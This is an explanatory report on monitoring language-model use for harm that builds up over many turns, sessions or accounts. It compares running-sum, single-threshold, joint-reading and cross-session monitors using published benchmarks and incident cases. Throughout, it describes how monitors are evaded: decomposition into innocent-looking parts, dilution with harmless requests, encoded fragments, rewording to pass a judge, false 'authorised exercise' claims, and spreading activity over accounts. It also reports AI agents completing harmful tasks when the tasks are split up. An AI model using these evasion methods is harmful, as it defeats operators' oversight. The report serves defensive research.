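A bet illustrates the reason for this threshold. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets on each turn, at fair odds, that the conversation is harmful. The gambler's money after each turn equals the likelihood ratio. If the conversation is harmless, the expected amount stays at 1 dollar. The chance of ever reaching 100 dollars is then at most 1%, because with a higher chance, a gambler who stopped at 100 dollars would have an expected amount above 1 dollar. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers all turns together. It doesn't require the scores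 to be independent, because the ratio uses the probability of the whole sequence.

If the turns are independent, the logarithm of the ratio is a running sum like CUSUM's, but without the floor at zero. The earlier alarm threshold of 4 corresponds to a ratio of about 55, so the running sum would flag at most 1.8% of harmless conversations. The table compares this sum with CUSUM, using the same values of 0.8 and −0.5.

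| Turns in the conversation | CUSUM raises the alarm | Running sum raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All suspicious | Turn 5 | Turn 5 |
| Alternating, starting with a suspicious one | Turn 23 | Turn 23 |
| One suspicious, then two harmless, repeated | Never | Never |
| Twenty harmless, then all suspicious | Turn 25 | Turn 38 |

In the last row, the running sum falls to −10 during the harmless opening, so the suspicious turns first have to bring it back up to zero. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total can't fall below zero, but for the same reason it can't provide a limit that holds for conversations of any length.

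In practice, nobody knows the exact probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a simple classifier for each step on all the scores up to that point. Errors in these estimates can make the bet unfair, and an alarm at 1/α may then flag more harmless cases than the operator allowed.

They therefore also set the alarm threshold from data. The operator collects harmless conversations, records the highest ratio each one reached, and chooses a threshold that few of them exceeded. Because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance, the operator needs at least 299 harmless conversations to be 95% confident of flagging at most 1% of harmless conversations, and at least 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. At these minimum sample sizes, the threshold is the highest ratio in the sample. The guarantee applies only to traffic like the sample, and it doesn't cover how much harm the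 system will detect.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on mathematics and question answering, where it had to detect early when an AI system was heading for a wrong answer. It kept the false-positive rate within the limit on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, they allowed a false-positive rate of 40%. E-valuator caught 78% of the failures with an actual false-positive rate of 31%, while a single threshold on the raw score, calibrated the same way, caught 36% with a false-positive rate of 12%.

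This comparison overstates E-valuator's advantage because the single threshold used much less of the false-positive budget. The threshold may have used less because some of the monitors were language models that wrote out a probability as text, and such scores tend to take only a few values. Both settings also flag far too many harmless cases for a safety system to use.

### One threshold on a score that reads everything so far

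*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler rule against E-valuator. At each step, the monitor reads everything so far and gives a score, and the system raises an alarm the first time a score passes a fixed threshold. The rule doesn't add up the scores or keep any other record of them.

The system uses labelled examples to choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of harmless examples flagged within the false-positive limit, after a small correction for sample size. A harmless example counts as flagged if any of its scores passes the threshold. With 999 harmless examples and a limit of 1%, for instance, the threshold may flag at most nine. This method keeps the false-positive rate within the limit on average over possible samples. A stricter version keeps it there with high probability for the sample actually used.

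*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes the same kind of alarm, with a single threshold on a risk score for the conversation so far.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the rules on three datasets. In MATH, a monitor scored each step of a solution to a math problem. In FineHarm, a monitor trained for the task read single AI responses word by word as they appeared. Only the third dataset, Anthropic's Red Teaming data, contained multi-turn conversations. At each turn, Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, received the whole conversation so far.

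On MATH, the stricter single threshold detected about as many wrong answers as the version of E-valuator with a threshold set from data. On FineHarm, the single thresholds detected the most harm, close to 100%. On Red Teaming, the only dataset of conversations, the same version of E-valuator detected the most, though no method reached 80%.

The single thresholds also raised alarms earlier on all three datasets. Schirmer and colleagues measured delay as the share of the sequence that had passed before the alarm, and averaged it only over the harmful cases that each rule detected. So a rule that catches extra, difficult cases late looks slower, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. This may explain some of E-valuator's delay on Red Teaming, where it detected more harmful cases, but it can't easily explain the delay on FineHarm, where the single thresholds detected more.

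### Why the simple rule can compete

A monitor that rereads the conversation at every turn can accumulate suspicion itself. If its score is a calibrated probability of harm given everything written so far, the score rises and falls with the likelihood ratio of the whole text, so a threshold on the score is also a threshold on a running likelihood ratio.

The latest score already includes the evidence from earlier turns, so adding earlier scores to it would count that evidence again. For example, one alarming message at turn 2 could raise every later score, and a running total would count each increase as new evidence.

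The argument fails if the monitor uses the history poorly. Earlier scores may then contain information missing from the latest one, and E-valuator can recover some of it because its classifiers receive the full sequence of scores. This may be why E-valuator did better on Red Teaming.

Llama Guard does seem to perform worse when it can read the earlier turns. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested a small version of Llama Guard 3 with and without this history, at a false-positive rate of 5%. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a larger share of attacks got through with the history, and in one of these the share rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. In the other three, all of which used attacks written by people, the history reduced the share by two to four percentage points. Perhaps the harmless earlier turns obscured the harmful last one, which would be another form of dilution.

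Zhang and colleagues improved their monitors by combining the classifier's score with a second score, which measures how much the latest turn differs from the most similar turns in a collection of harmless conversations. They tried several ways of combining the two, including adding them and stopping when either passed its own threshold. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the combination they selected on separate data missed 19.8% of human-written attacks, while the best single classifier missed 31.4%.

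Conf-Guard also sets its threshold using attacks instead of harmless conversations. The operator chooses a share of attacks to stop, such as 95%, and the method finds the least strict threshold that stops that share in a sample of attacks, with a small correction for sample size. If new attacks resemble the sample, the system is guaranteed to stop at least that share of them before the model gives a harmful answer. This resemblance is harder to ensure for attacks than for harmless traffic. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

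A single threshold doesn't account for conversation length. Long conversations have more chances to exceed it, so a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations overall could flag 0.5% of the short ones and 5% of the long ones. Schirmer and colleagues suggest setting a different threshold for each step. An operator could also calibrate separately for short and long conversations, given enough harmless examples of each.

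To choose between the designs, an operator can run the same monitor twice on recorded conversations, once on each turn alone and once on the conversation so far. The operator then feeds the first set of scores into a CUSUM and the second into a single-threshold rule, with both set to flag the same share of harmless conversations. The recordings should include attacks with many harmless turns between the suspicious ones, which the CUSUM is most likely to miss. Both rules restart with each conversation, so neither will catch harm that a user spreads over several conversations.

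## What if none of the separate scores is raised?

If harmful parts score the same as harmless ones, adding the scores will usually catch no more than checking them one by one. The system then has to give one monitor all the parts together. In one test on decomposition attacks, doing this cut the share of attacks that got through from 22% to 4%, though the test allowed a high rate of false alarms. Joint reading fails when the monitor can't decode the harmful content, and it can make detection worse when the monitor is told to look for the wrong thing.

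### The limit on monitors of single parts

Hu and Wang's proof also covers parts that differ slightly from harmless text. Hu and Wang measure the difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between how often harmful and harmless parts have any particular feature or combination of features. If the distance is 0.01, a phrase that occurs in 2% of harmless parts can occur in at most 3% of harmful ones.

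The limit follows almost directly. A monitor with a threshold flags some set of parts, and belonging to that set is itself a feature. So if the distance is at most ε, then:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ ε

This holds however good the monitor is. In the ten-monitor example, harm raises a normally distributed score by one standard deviation, which gives a distance of about 0.38. A distance of 0.01 corresponds to raising the score by only 0.025 standard deviations.

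A union rule gives the monitor several chances to catch the same task. Suppose a task has K parts and the monitor flags a share α of harmless parts. It then flags at most α + ε of harmful parts, and the chance that it flags at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances:

detection rate ≤ K(α + ε)

With ten parts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% for each part and an ε of 0.01, the union rule detects at most 10 × 1.1%, or 11%, of harmful tasks. It also flags up to 1% of harmless ones.

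Actual detection can be far below the 11% ceiling. The union rule gets close to it if, for example, one harmful part in a hundred contains a giveaway that harmless parts never contain. If harm instead raises every score by 0.025 standard deviations, and both methods are set to flag 1% of harmless tasks, the union rule detects about 1.1% of harmful tasks and a sum of the ten scores detects about 1.2%.

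### What the scores can still reveal together

The bound for the union rule doesn't apply to rules that consider the scores jointly. But if the parts are independent, a similar bound applies to every rule, including a weighted sum. If the ten parts of a harmless task are replaced with harmful ones, one at a time, each replacement changes the chance of a flag by at most ε, so all ten change it by at most 10ε. With an ε of 0.01 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no rule can detect more than 11% of the harmful tasks. With 1,000 parts, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits detection, so a very faint signal could still build up over a very long conversation.

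Scores that aren't independent can reveal harm even when each one looks normal. Suppose a task has ten parts, and each part scores either 0.02 or 0.03 with equal chances. In harmless tasks the ten scores vary independently, while in harmful tasks all ten are the same. A single score can't distinguish the two kinds of task, because harmful and harmless parts score 0.03 equally often. But a rule that flags a task when all ten scores match detects every harmful task and flags only 2 in 1,024 harmless ones.

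Patterns in real scores are unlikely to be so easy to use. An operator would have to know which pattern to look for, and harmless tasks have patterns too, since most people stick to one subject for a while. If every part of every task scores 0.02, there is no pattern to find, so no rule based on the scores can help. The text of the parts may still reveal the harm, because a score keeps only a little of the text's information.

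### Joining the parts isn't always enough

After Hu and Wang removed the telltale features from the attack fragments, AgentDojo's trained detector did no better than chance on single fragments. Joining the fragments into one text left its AUROC at about 0.50. (AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A different check, which tested whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single object, reached 1.00. The researchers designed this check for this kind of attack, which probably contributed to the perfect score.

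In their main experiments, an attacker hid parts of a malicious program in three ordinary-looking reports, and a final agent put them together and ran the program. The researchers set each monitor to block 5% of harmless runs and tested it on 50 attacks.

| What the monitor worked on | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Each fragment alone | 0 |
| All the fragments, still encoded | 0 |
| All the fragments, after trying standard decoding methods | 0 |
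| All the fragments, with a language model guessing at the hidden content | 6 |
| All the fragments, using AgentDojo's detector | 10 |
| All the fragments, decoded by a known method | 50 |

The researchers gave the monitor in the last row the family of encodings the attacker used, an advantage no operator can count on. Its result shows only that the evidence was there for a monitor that could decode it. The language model labeled 76% of the attacks suspicious, but also 34% of the harmless runs.

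A monitor can also respond to the wrong feature of the joined text. Hu and Wang trained one only on harmless runs, and it ranked assembled attacks above harmless text with an AUROC of 0.87 by detecting traces of computer code. When the harmless runs contained real programming work, a monitor that relied on the same signal ranked them above the attacks, and the AUROC dropped to 0.09.

These attacks are especially hard to catch by reading the parts together, because the attacker encoded the parts as well as splitting them. Many decomposition attacks use plain requests, which a language model can read without decoding, so the monitor only has to work out what the requests would achieve together.

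Kothamasu and colleagues found that most of the AI agents they tested refused far fewer harmful tasks when they couldn't see the whole task at once. Six of the seven agents refused 88 to 96% of the tasks when they received each one as a single request, and fully completed at most 3%. When they received the same tasks in parts, with the conversation history erased after each part, they refused only 6 to 17% and fully completed 43 to 68%.

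The contrast exaggerates what a monitor could achieve by reading the parts together. The single request stated the harmful objective outright, but a monitor that receives all the parts has to infer it. The researchers didn't test the agents with the parts in one continuous conversation, which would have been a closer comparison.

### Reading the request and the answer together

The simplest form of joint reading is to show one monitor both the user's request and the model's answer. Anthropic's earlier safeguards used two classifiers, one for the request and a smaller one for the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe how attackers got past them. Some scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text. Others got the model to answer in coded language that makes sense only when read with the request.

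They replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the request first and then rereads it along with the answer as the model writes. This was their standard request classifier, with no special training for the task. Paid testers then attacked both systems, with each system's thresholds set so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

| | Separate classifiers | Joint classifier |
|---|---|---|
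| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | 0.01871 | 0.00885 |
| Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The vulnerability rate fell by more than half, but two vulnerabilities are too few for a precise estimate. If the joint classifier had been as vulnerable as the pair, testers would still have had about a 21% chance of finding two or fewer. The time they needed also suggests an improvement. They found four attacks on the separate classifiers that got answers to all eight test questions, after 27 hours on average. They found one such attack on the joint classifier, after 100 hours.

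The joint classifier also refused about half as much production traffic, so it didn't become more robust by refusing more. But joint reading may not explain the whole improvement. The new system used a larger model to read answers and cost about 50% more to run. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much.

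### Sequential monitors for decomposition attacks

A sequential monitor applies the same idea to a series of requests. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. After each new request, a language model reads all the requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a malicious goal. To test this, the team split harmful tasks into innocent-looking steps, with people checking the results. According to Pramod and colleagues' summary, monitors that read the accumulated requests did better than those that read one at a time, and worked well even with cheap models. Mixing unrelated harmless requests into the series made the attacks harder to recognise.

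Pramod and colleagues built the decomposition part of their benchmark from the same split tasks. Each harmful task has three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. A language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tool calls, which turned the lists of requests into full conversations. The researchers also used Gemma 4 as the monitor, with several sets of instructions. They allowed each version to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations.

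The version that read everything so far detected 95.6% of the harmful conversations, compared with 78.4% for the version that read only the agent's current message. The advantage doesn't seem to depend on Gemma, because reading the whole conversation raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09 with all nine monitor models tested both ways.

Mixing in harmless requests made little difference. The researchers inserted one into about half the gaps between harmful requests, which lowered detection by one to five percentage points, depending on the instructions. This kind of dilution weakens a running total much more. In the CUSUM example, two harmless turns after each suspicious one kept the alarm from ever going off.

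But the single-message monitor caught 78% of these attacks, so most of them must have left clear signals in single messages. The monitor read the agent's actions, and an agent carrying out a harmful task usually has to do something that looks bad on its own, such as sending a phishing email. The researchers also calculated detection rates only for conversations with at least one concretely harmful action, which left out 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations. So the results show that context helps when the parts give faint or even strong signals, but not how well it works when every part looks innocent.

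A false-positive rate of 10% is also far too high for most services. Among 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, the monitor that reads everything would catch about 956 of the harmful ones and flag up to 9,900 harmless ones. At a false-positive limit of 2%, most of the main versions had no usable threshold, because they gave the highest possible score to more than 2% of harmless conversations.

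### Flags that come too early

Pramod and colleagues also measured whether a monitor's first flag came at a useful time. They defined a harm window that starts when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when it carries out the final goal. In one conversation, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, decides to send it at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag on the draft counts as early.

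The table compares four ways of instructing the Gemma monitor. The one that uses quotations makes one call to the model to pick out suspicious passages from the conversation, and a second call to score them with only the user's first message as background.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition attacks detected | First flag inside the harm window | AUROC on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
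| Current message, judging the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Whole conversation, judging the intent of the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Selected quotations | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |

The monitor that judged the tasks' intent detected the most attacks but had the worst timing, in large part because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. If only flags on the agent's messages count, its share inside the window rises from 16.6% to 41.0%.

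Many of the other early flags were reasonable too. The researchers examined 21 of them, from three versions of the monitor. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for a target's passwords, and two were for steps that were already harmful. One had no basis in the conversation. An operator who wants to prevent harm might welcome a warning at the drafting stage, though a reviewer would have less evidence then.

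The apparent timing advantage of reading the whole conversation also depends on how the thresholds are set. For the table, the researchers picked the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test conversations themselves. When they set thresholds using separate harmless conversations, as an operator would have to, only 26% of first flags from the monitor that judged the latest action in context fell inside the window, compared with 33% for the single-message monitor. Detection rates hardly changed, so context clearly helped to identify harmful conversations but not to locate the harm.

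Early flags matter more if the agent would have refused. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations up to the point where the agent first committed to harm, and replaced that step with a refusal. The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks flagged 95% of these conversations, the one that judged the latest action flagged 47%, and the single-message monitor flagged 28%. The researchers count these flags as false positives because no harm followed. An operator deciding whether to keep trusting the user could reasonably disagree, since the user had still asked for the harmful steps.

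### The question the monitor has to answer

In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction comes from material the agent reads while working, such as an email, rather than from the user. The monitor that judged the tasks' intent did little better than chance on these attacks, with an AUROC of 0.521. It couldn't meet the 10% limit, because even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of harmless conversations.

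The reason is that every conversation in this part of the benchmark contained a malicious instruction. In the harmful ones the agent obeyed it, and in the harmless ones the agent ignored it and finished the user's task. A monitor that looks for malicious content finds it in both kinds of conversation. When the researchers told the monitor to judge the agent's latest action instead, its AUROC rose to 0.985 and it detected 99.7% of the attacks. On decomposition attacks, the same change lowered the AUROC by only 0.008.

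Giving a monitor more text can therefore make it less accurate. The single-message monitor's input didn't include the injected instruction in the email, so the instruction couldn't affect its score, and its AUROC was 0.921. The monitor that scored selected quotations did about as well as the one that scored the latest action using the whole conversation as context. Pramod and colleagues adapted the quotation monitor from work by Arike and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors often do better with less information.

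All these results come from artificial conversations. One model wrote every reply, language models labelled where the harm began in the decomposition attacks, and nobody tried to adapt the attacks to the monitors. The gap between 0.521 and 0.985 is too large for these limitations to explain easily, but the exact detection rates could be quite different in real traffic.

### How far joint reading reaches

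Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes a lot of computation. For a conversation of 30 equally long messages, about the average length of the benchmark's main harmful conversations, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages' worth of text, more than 15 times as much as reading each message once. Operators can avoid much of this work by storing the monitor's computations on the earlier text, as Cunningham and colleagues did for their joint classifier. Using a smaller model also reduces computation. On decomposition attacks, monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model. For prompt injection, the same small model reached only 0.81 when judging the agent's actions, compared with 0.98 for a 27-billion-parameter model.

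Even a longer history may not be enough when harm builds up slowly. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden side task over a series of code changes. Monitors that received more history missed it, and only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. This suggests combining joint reading with a running record.

A monitor can also read the parts together only if it receives all of them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that a monitor caught essentially all decomposition attacks within one agent's context, but only about 20% when the attacker spread the parts over separate accounts.

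## Can harm spread over many sessions or accounts be detected?

Harm spread over many sessions can sometimes be detected if the operator can tell which sessions belong to the same person. The operator can then count how often a monitor flags that person, or have one monitor read the person's most suspicious messages together. In small tests, reading messages together caught more harm than checking them separately, but it also raised many false alarms. Both methods fail when someone spreads the activity over accounts that the operator can't link.

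### Why one flag means little in a long history

Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless messages. A harmless user who sends 5,000 messages will get five flags on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. An operator who reviewed every flagged user would review nearly all of its heavy users.

An operator could instead require 15 flags. If flags are independent, their number closely follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Only about 0.02% of harmless users with 5,000 messages would then reach 15 flags. If a user hides 150 harmful messages among the 5,000 and the monitor misses 90% of them, the user's expected count might still be 20. The 15-flag threshold would catch about 90% of users with that expected count.

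The threshold has to rise with the length of the history. A harmless user with 50,000 messages gets 50 flags on average, and only 0.02% of such users get 77 or more. A threshold of 77 is about 1.5 times the average, compared with three times for 5,000 messages, so a longer history can reveal a smaller excess. But years of harmless use can also hide a recent change. Counting only recent messages avoids this, as does CUSUM, whose running total never falls below zero.

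Reaching the threshold justifies an investigation but doesn't prove harm. A harmful user with an expected count of 20 flags is about 330 times as likely to get exactly 15 as a harmless user with an expected count of five. But if one user in 1,000 is harmful, a user with 15 flags is still about three times as likely to be harmless as harmful.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but they often come in bursts, for example when a novelist spends an evening on a murder scene. If they always came in groups of five, a harmless user would need only three groups to reach 15 flags, and about 8% of harmless users with 5,000 messages would reach that number. Counting flagged conversations instead of flagged messages would remove much of this problem.

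It also assumes that all harmless users have the same false-positive rate. A toxicologist or an emergency doctor might trigger flags on 0.4% of messages, an average of 20 in 5,000, which is the same as the harmful user. Among 100,000 users with 5,000 messages each, including 100 harmful users and 1,000 such professionals, the 15-flag rule would select about 90 harmful users, 895 professionals and 22 others. Raising the threshold wouldn't separate the harmful users from the professionals, because their flag counts follow the same distribution. The operator would need other information, such as a verified employer or a reviewer's reading of the flagged messages.

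### Keeping the most suspicious messages

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested whether a monitor does better when it reads a user's suspicious queries together. It studied decomposition attacks that send each part as a separate query.

The test needed questions that safe models refuse and weak models can't answer, since an attacker would otherwise have no reason to split them. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rewrite existing multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics into 4,800 questions that were more harmful. They kept the 4,042 whose answers several strong models agreed on, then narrowed these to the 1,227 that Claude models refused, and finally to 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong. They also produced 15 cybersecurity questions the same way.

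GPT-5 gave the right answer to about 1% of the biology questions when asked directly, but a small open-weight model got 51% right by splitting the questions and combining GPT-5's answers to the parts. A stronger open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, gained nothing from GPT-5's help, because it already answered 73% correctly on its own.

In the detection test, monitors had to distinguish parts of these questions from parts of similar questions that models normally answer. Llama Guard 3 scored each query alone and had an AUROC of 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after it was trained on examples of the same attack.

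The researchers then kept a buffer of each user's 30 highest-scoring queries so far, which a language model read to decide whether the user was harmful. AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard made this decision, but from 0.71 to 0.86 when the larger Llama-3-70B did. Apparently, a model gains more from seeing several queries together if it can work out what they have in common.

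An attacker can dilute harmful queries with harmless ones. This defeats a monitor that reads only the latest queries, because the harmless queries push the harmful ones out of its input. A buffer that keeps high-scoring queries regardless of age still scores each query separately, so harmful queries that score no higher than harmless ones enter it only by chance.

The table shows precision, the share of flags that were correct, with thresholds set to detect 90% of the harmful queries or users.

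| Share of a harmful user's queries that are harmful | Precision for single queries | Precision for users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | under 0.1% | 17.4% |

Brown and colleagues conclude that the buffer resists dilution far better, but the two columns measure different things. Precision for single queries necessarily falls as harmful queries become rarer, while precision for users depends on how common harmful users are. The buffer's steady precision is also suspicious. In the main experiment, users had at most 400 queries. If the same limit applied here, at a dilution of 1 in 4,000, fewer than one harmful user in ten would have sent even one harmful query. Detecting 90% of harmful users would then mean flagging most harmless users too. The AUROC figures are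 therefore better evidence for the buffer than this table.

### Reading across sessions

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a similar memory with two simpler designs. The benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set contains 26 attacks spread over many sessions, 14 ordinary harmless scenarios and 14 harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

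Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the scenarios in three ways. As a session judge, it read each session separately, and one flagged session was enough to flag the scenario. As a full-log reader, it read all the sessions in order. The third way was to read a memory of up to 50 fragments that a separate program had ranked as most worth keeping.

The second set contains the same scenarios, but a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reworded the sessions that the session judge had flagged. It tried up to six times to get each one past the judge while keeping details that connect the sessions, such as file names. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions.

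| Design | Attacks detected, original set (of 26) | Attacks detected, reworded set (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary (of 14) | False alarms, resembling attacks (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full-log reader | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Memory of 50 fragments | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The session judge and the full-log reader each lost nearly half of their detections. The session judge was bound to lose some because Opus reworded the sessions to get past it. The full-log reader's loss is more worrying because it had all the connecting details. No log filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so the reader wasn't missing any text.

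The memory lost only about a quarter of its detections. Of the 12 reworded attacks that the session judge missed, the memory caught six and the full-log reader five. Of the 14 that it still caught, the memory caught 13 and the full-log reader eight. So the memory helped mainly by keeping a suspicious session from being overlooked among harmless ones, and only slightly with attacks that no single session revealed.

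It is also unclear why the memory helped. Each attack scenario had only 22 to 40 messages, so if a fragment is one message, the memory had room for all of them. The improvement could have come from how the program merged and ordered the messages, or from the different instructions Claude received with them.

The benchmark is too small to settle which design is best. Azarafrooz recommends treating every figure as directional because the margins of error overlap. Claude models did all the judging and rewording, using first-draft instructions. Azarafrooz works for the company Intrinsec AI and has released the scenarios but not the code for the memory.

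A monitor that reads a user's history may read text the user wrote to influence it. Some attacks in CSTM-Bench end with a session in which the attacker claims that everything before it was an authorised exercise. If a monitor withdraws its alarm in response, the benchmark counts the attack as missed.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

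The attackers' software divided each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. The software kept track of the overall attack and combined results from different sessions. The operators also posed as employees of cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests.

Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second. This supports using volume and persistence as signals, because no single request reveals them, though a slower campaign might have lasted longer. Anthropic doesn't say in the report how many accounts the group used, how long it had been active or exactly what triggered detection.

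Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing early-detection systems and better ways to investigate operations spread over many sessions.

### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The complaint also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

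At two or three flags a week, the 15-flag rule in the earlier example would have selected the account within eight weeks. But the complaint doesn't show how many other accounts it would have selected. Many people who write about suicidal feelings are looking for help. For them, the right response might be a call from a trained person, and a ban could do harm.

A rule based only on a rising share of flagged messages might have missed the escalation. The complaint alleges that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. If each chat was one message, flags grew about as fast as messages, so the flagged share stayed at roughly 1%. The number and severity of the flags would have been better warnings.

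The last photograph Adam sent allegedly scored 0% for self-harm, although earlier conversations made its meaning clear. Adding up scores wouldn't have helped here, but a monitor that assessed the photograph together with those conversations might have detected the danger.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. The company told the court that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

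However, OpenAI acknowledged on the day the parents sued that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", in a post quoted in the complaint. It was also researching how to make them work across several conversations. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that month, had made significant progress in reducing flattery and emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). Those changes affect how the model answers but don't by themselves combine flags from a user's history.

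### How companies review accounts

OpenAI considers a user's past or repeat violations when it decides on penalties, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. Staff may review flagged content, and the company can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts.

More serious cases receive a fuller investigation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, reviewers assess the risk with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The criteria are flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of planned violence. Reviewers therefore also combine weak signals, but they use judgment instead of a formula.

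Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar process for misuse of Claude. Automated tools, staff or outside partners flag suspicious activity. Investigators then review it, try to work out who is responsible and ban the accounts involved.

A user whose account is banned can open another. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account that its automated system had flagged, but its reviewers decided the case didn't meet the threshold for telling the police. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after Canadian police named the user as the attacker in a shooting that killed eight people (Ground News, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). The company promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders and to change how it refers cases to the police.

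### Linking accounts

Spreading activity over several accounts makes a flag count much less effective. Suppose the harmful user who averages 20 flags in 5,000 messages divides those messages evenly over ten accounts. Each account averages two flags, while a harmless account with 500 messages averages 0.5. A threshold of five flags keeps the false-positive rate at about 0.02%, but it catches each harmful account only 5% of the time. The chance of catching at least one of the ten is 42%, compared with 90% if the user keeps to one account.

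If the operator can link the ten accounts, it can add their flags together and return to 90%. Without such links, even joint reading has little evidence to combine, which is why detection fell to about 20% in the earlier test with separate accounts.

Operators can look for shared payment details, network addresses and patterns of use. Brown and colleagues point out that creating and switching between accounts takes attackers effort and may itself look unusual. They suggest stricter identity or payment checks, though these would also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

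Well-funded groups can afford many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning abilities to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. One pool contained nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned it, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and activity on that scale is easier to notice across all the accounts together than in any one of them.

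In another case, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of dating apps that advertised its members as human. The personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

Several people can also share one account. Anthropic traced one such account to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If twelve harmless customers each send 5,000 messages through one account, the account would draw about 60 false flags on average. Wrongly linking the accounts of people on the same university network would cause the same problem. Before adding up flags, an operator therefore needs evidence that the activity comes from one person or group, and a threshold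 that accounts for the combined number of messages.

### Retention and privacy

Deleting old records limits detection in much the same way as splitting activity across accounts. If a user sends 500 messages a month and the operator deletes each message after a month, each monthly count is like the count for one of the ten accounts.

Anthropic argues that it must keep data to offer safe access to its models' most advanced biology capabilities. It found researchers linked to hostile states evading its controls, in some cases by abusing zero data retention, under which the company doesn't store a customer's exchanges. A search of 30 days of activity linked to such states' institutions found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

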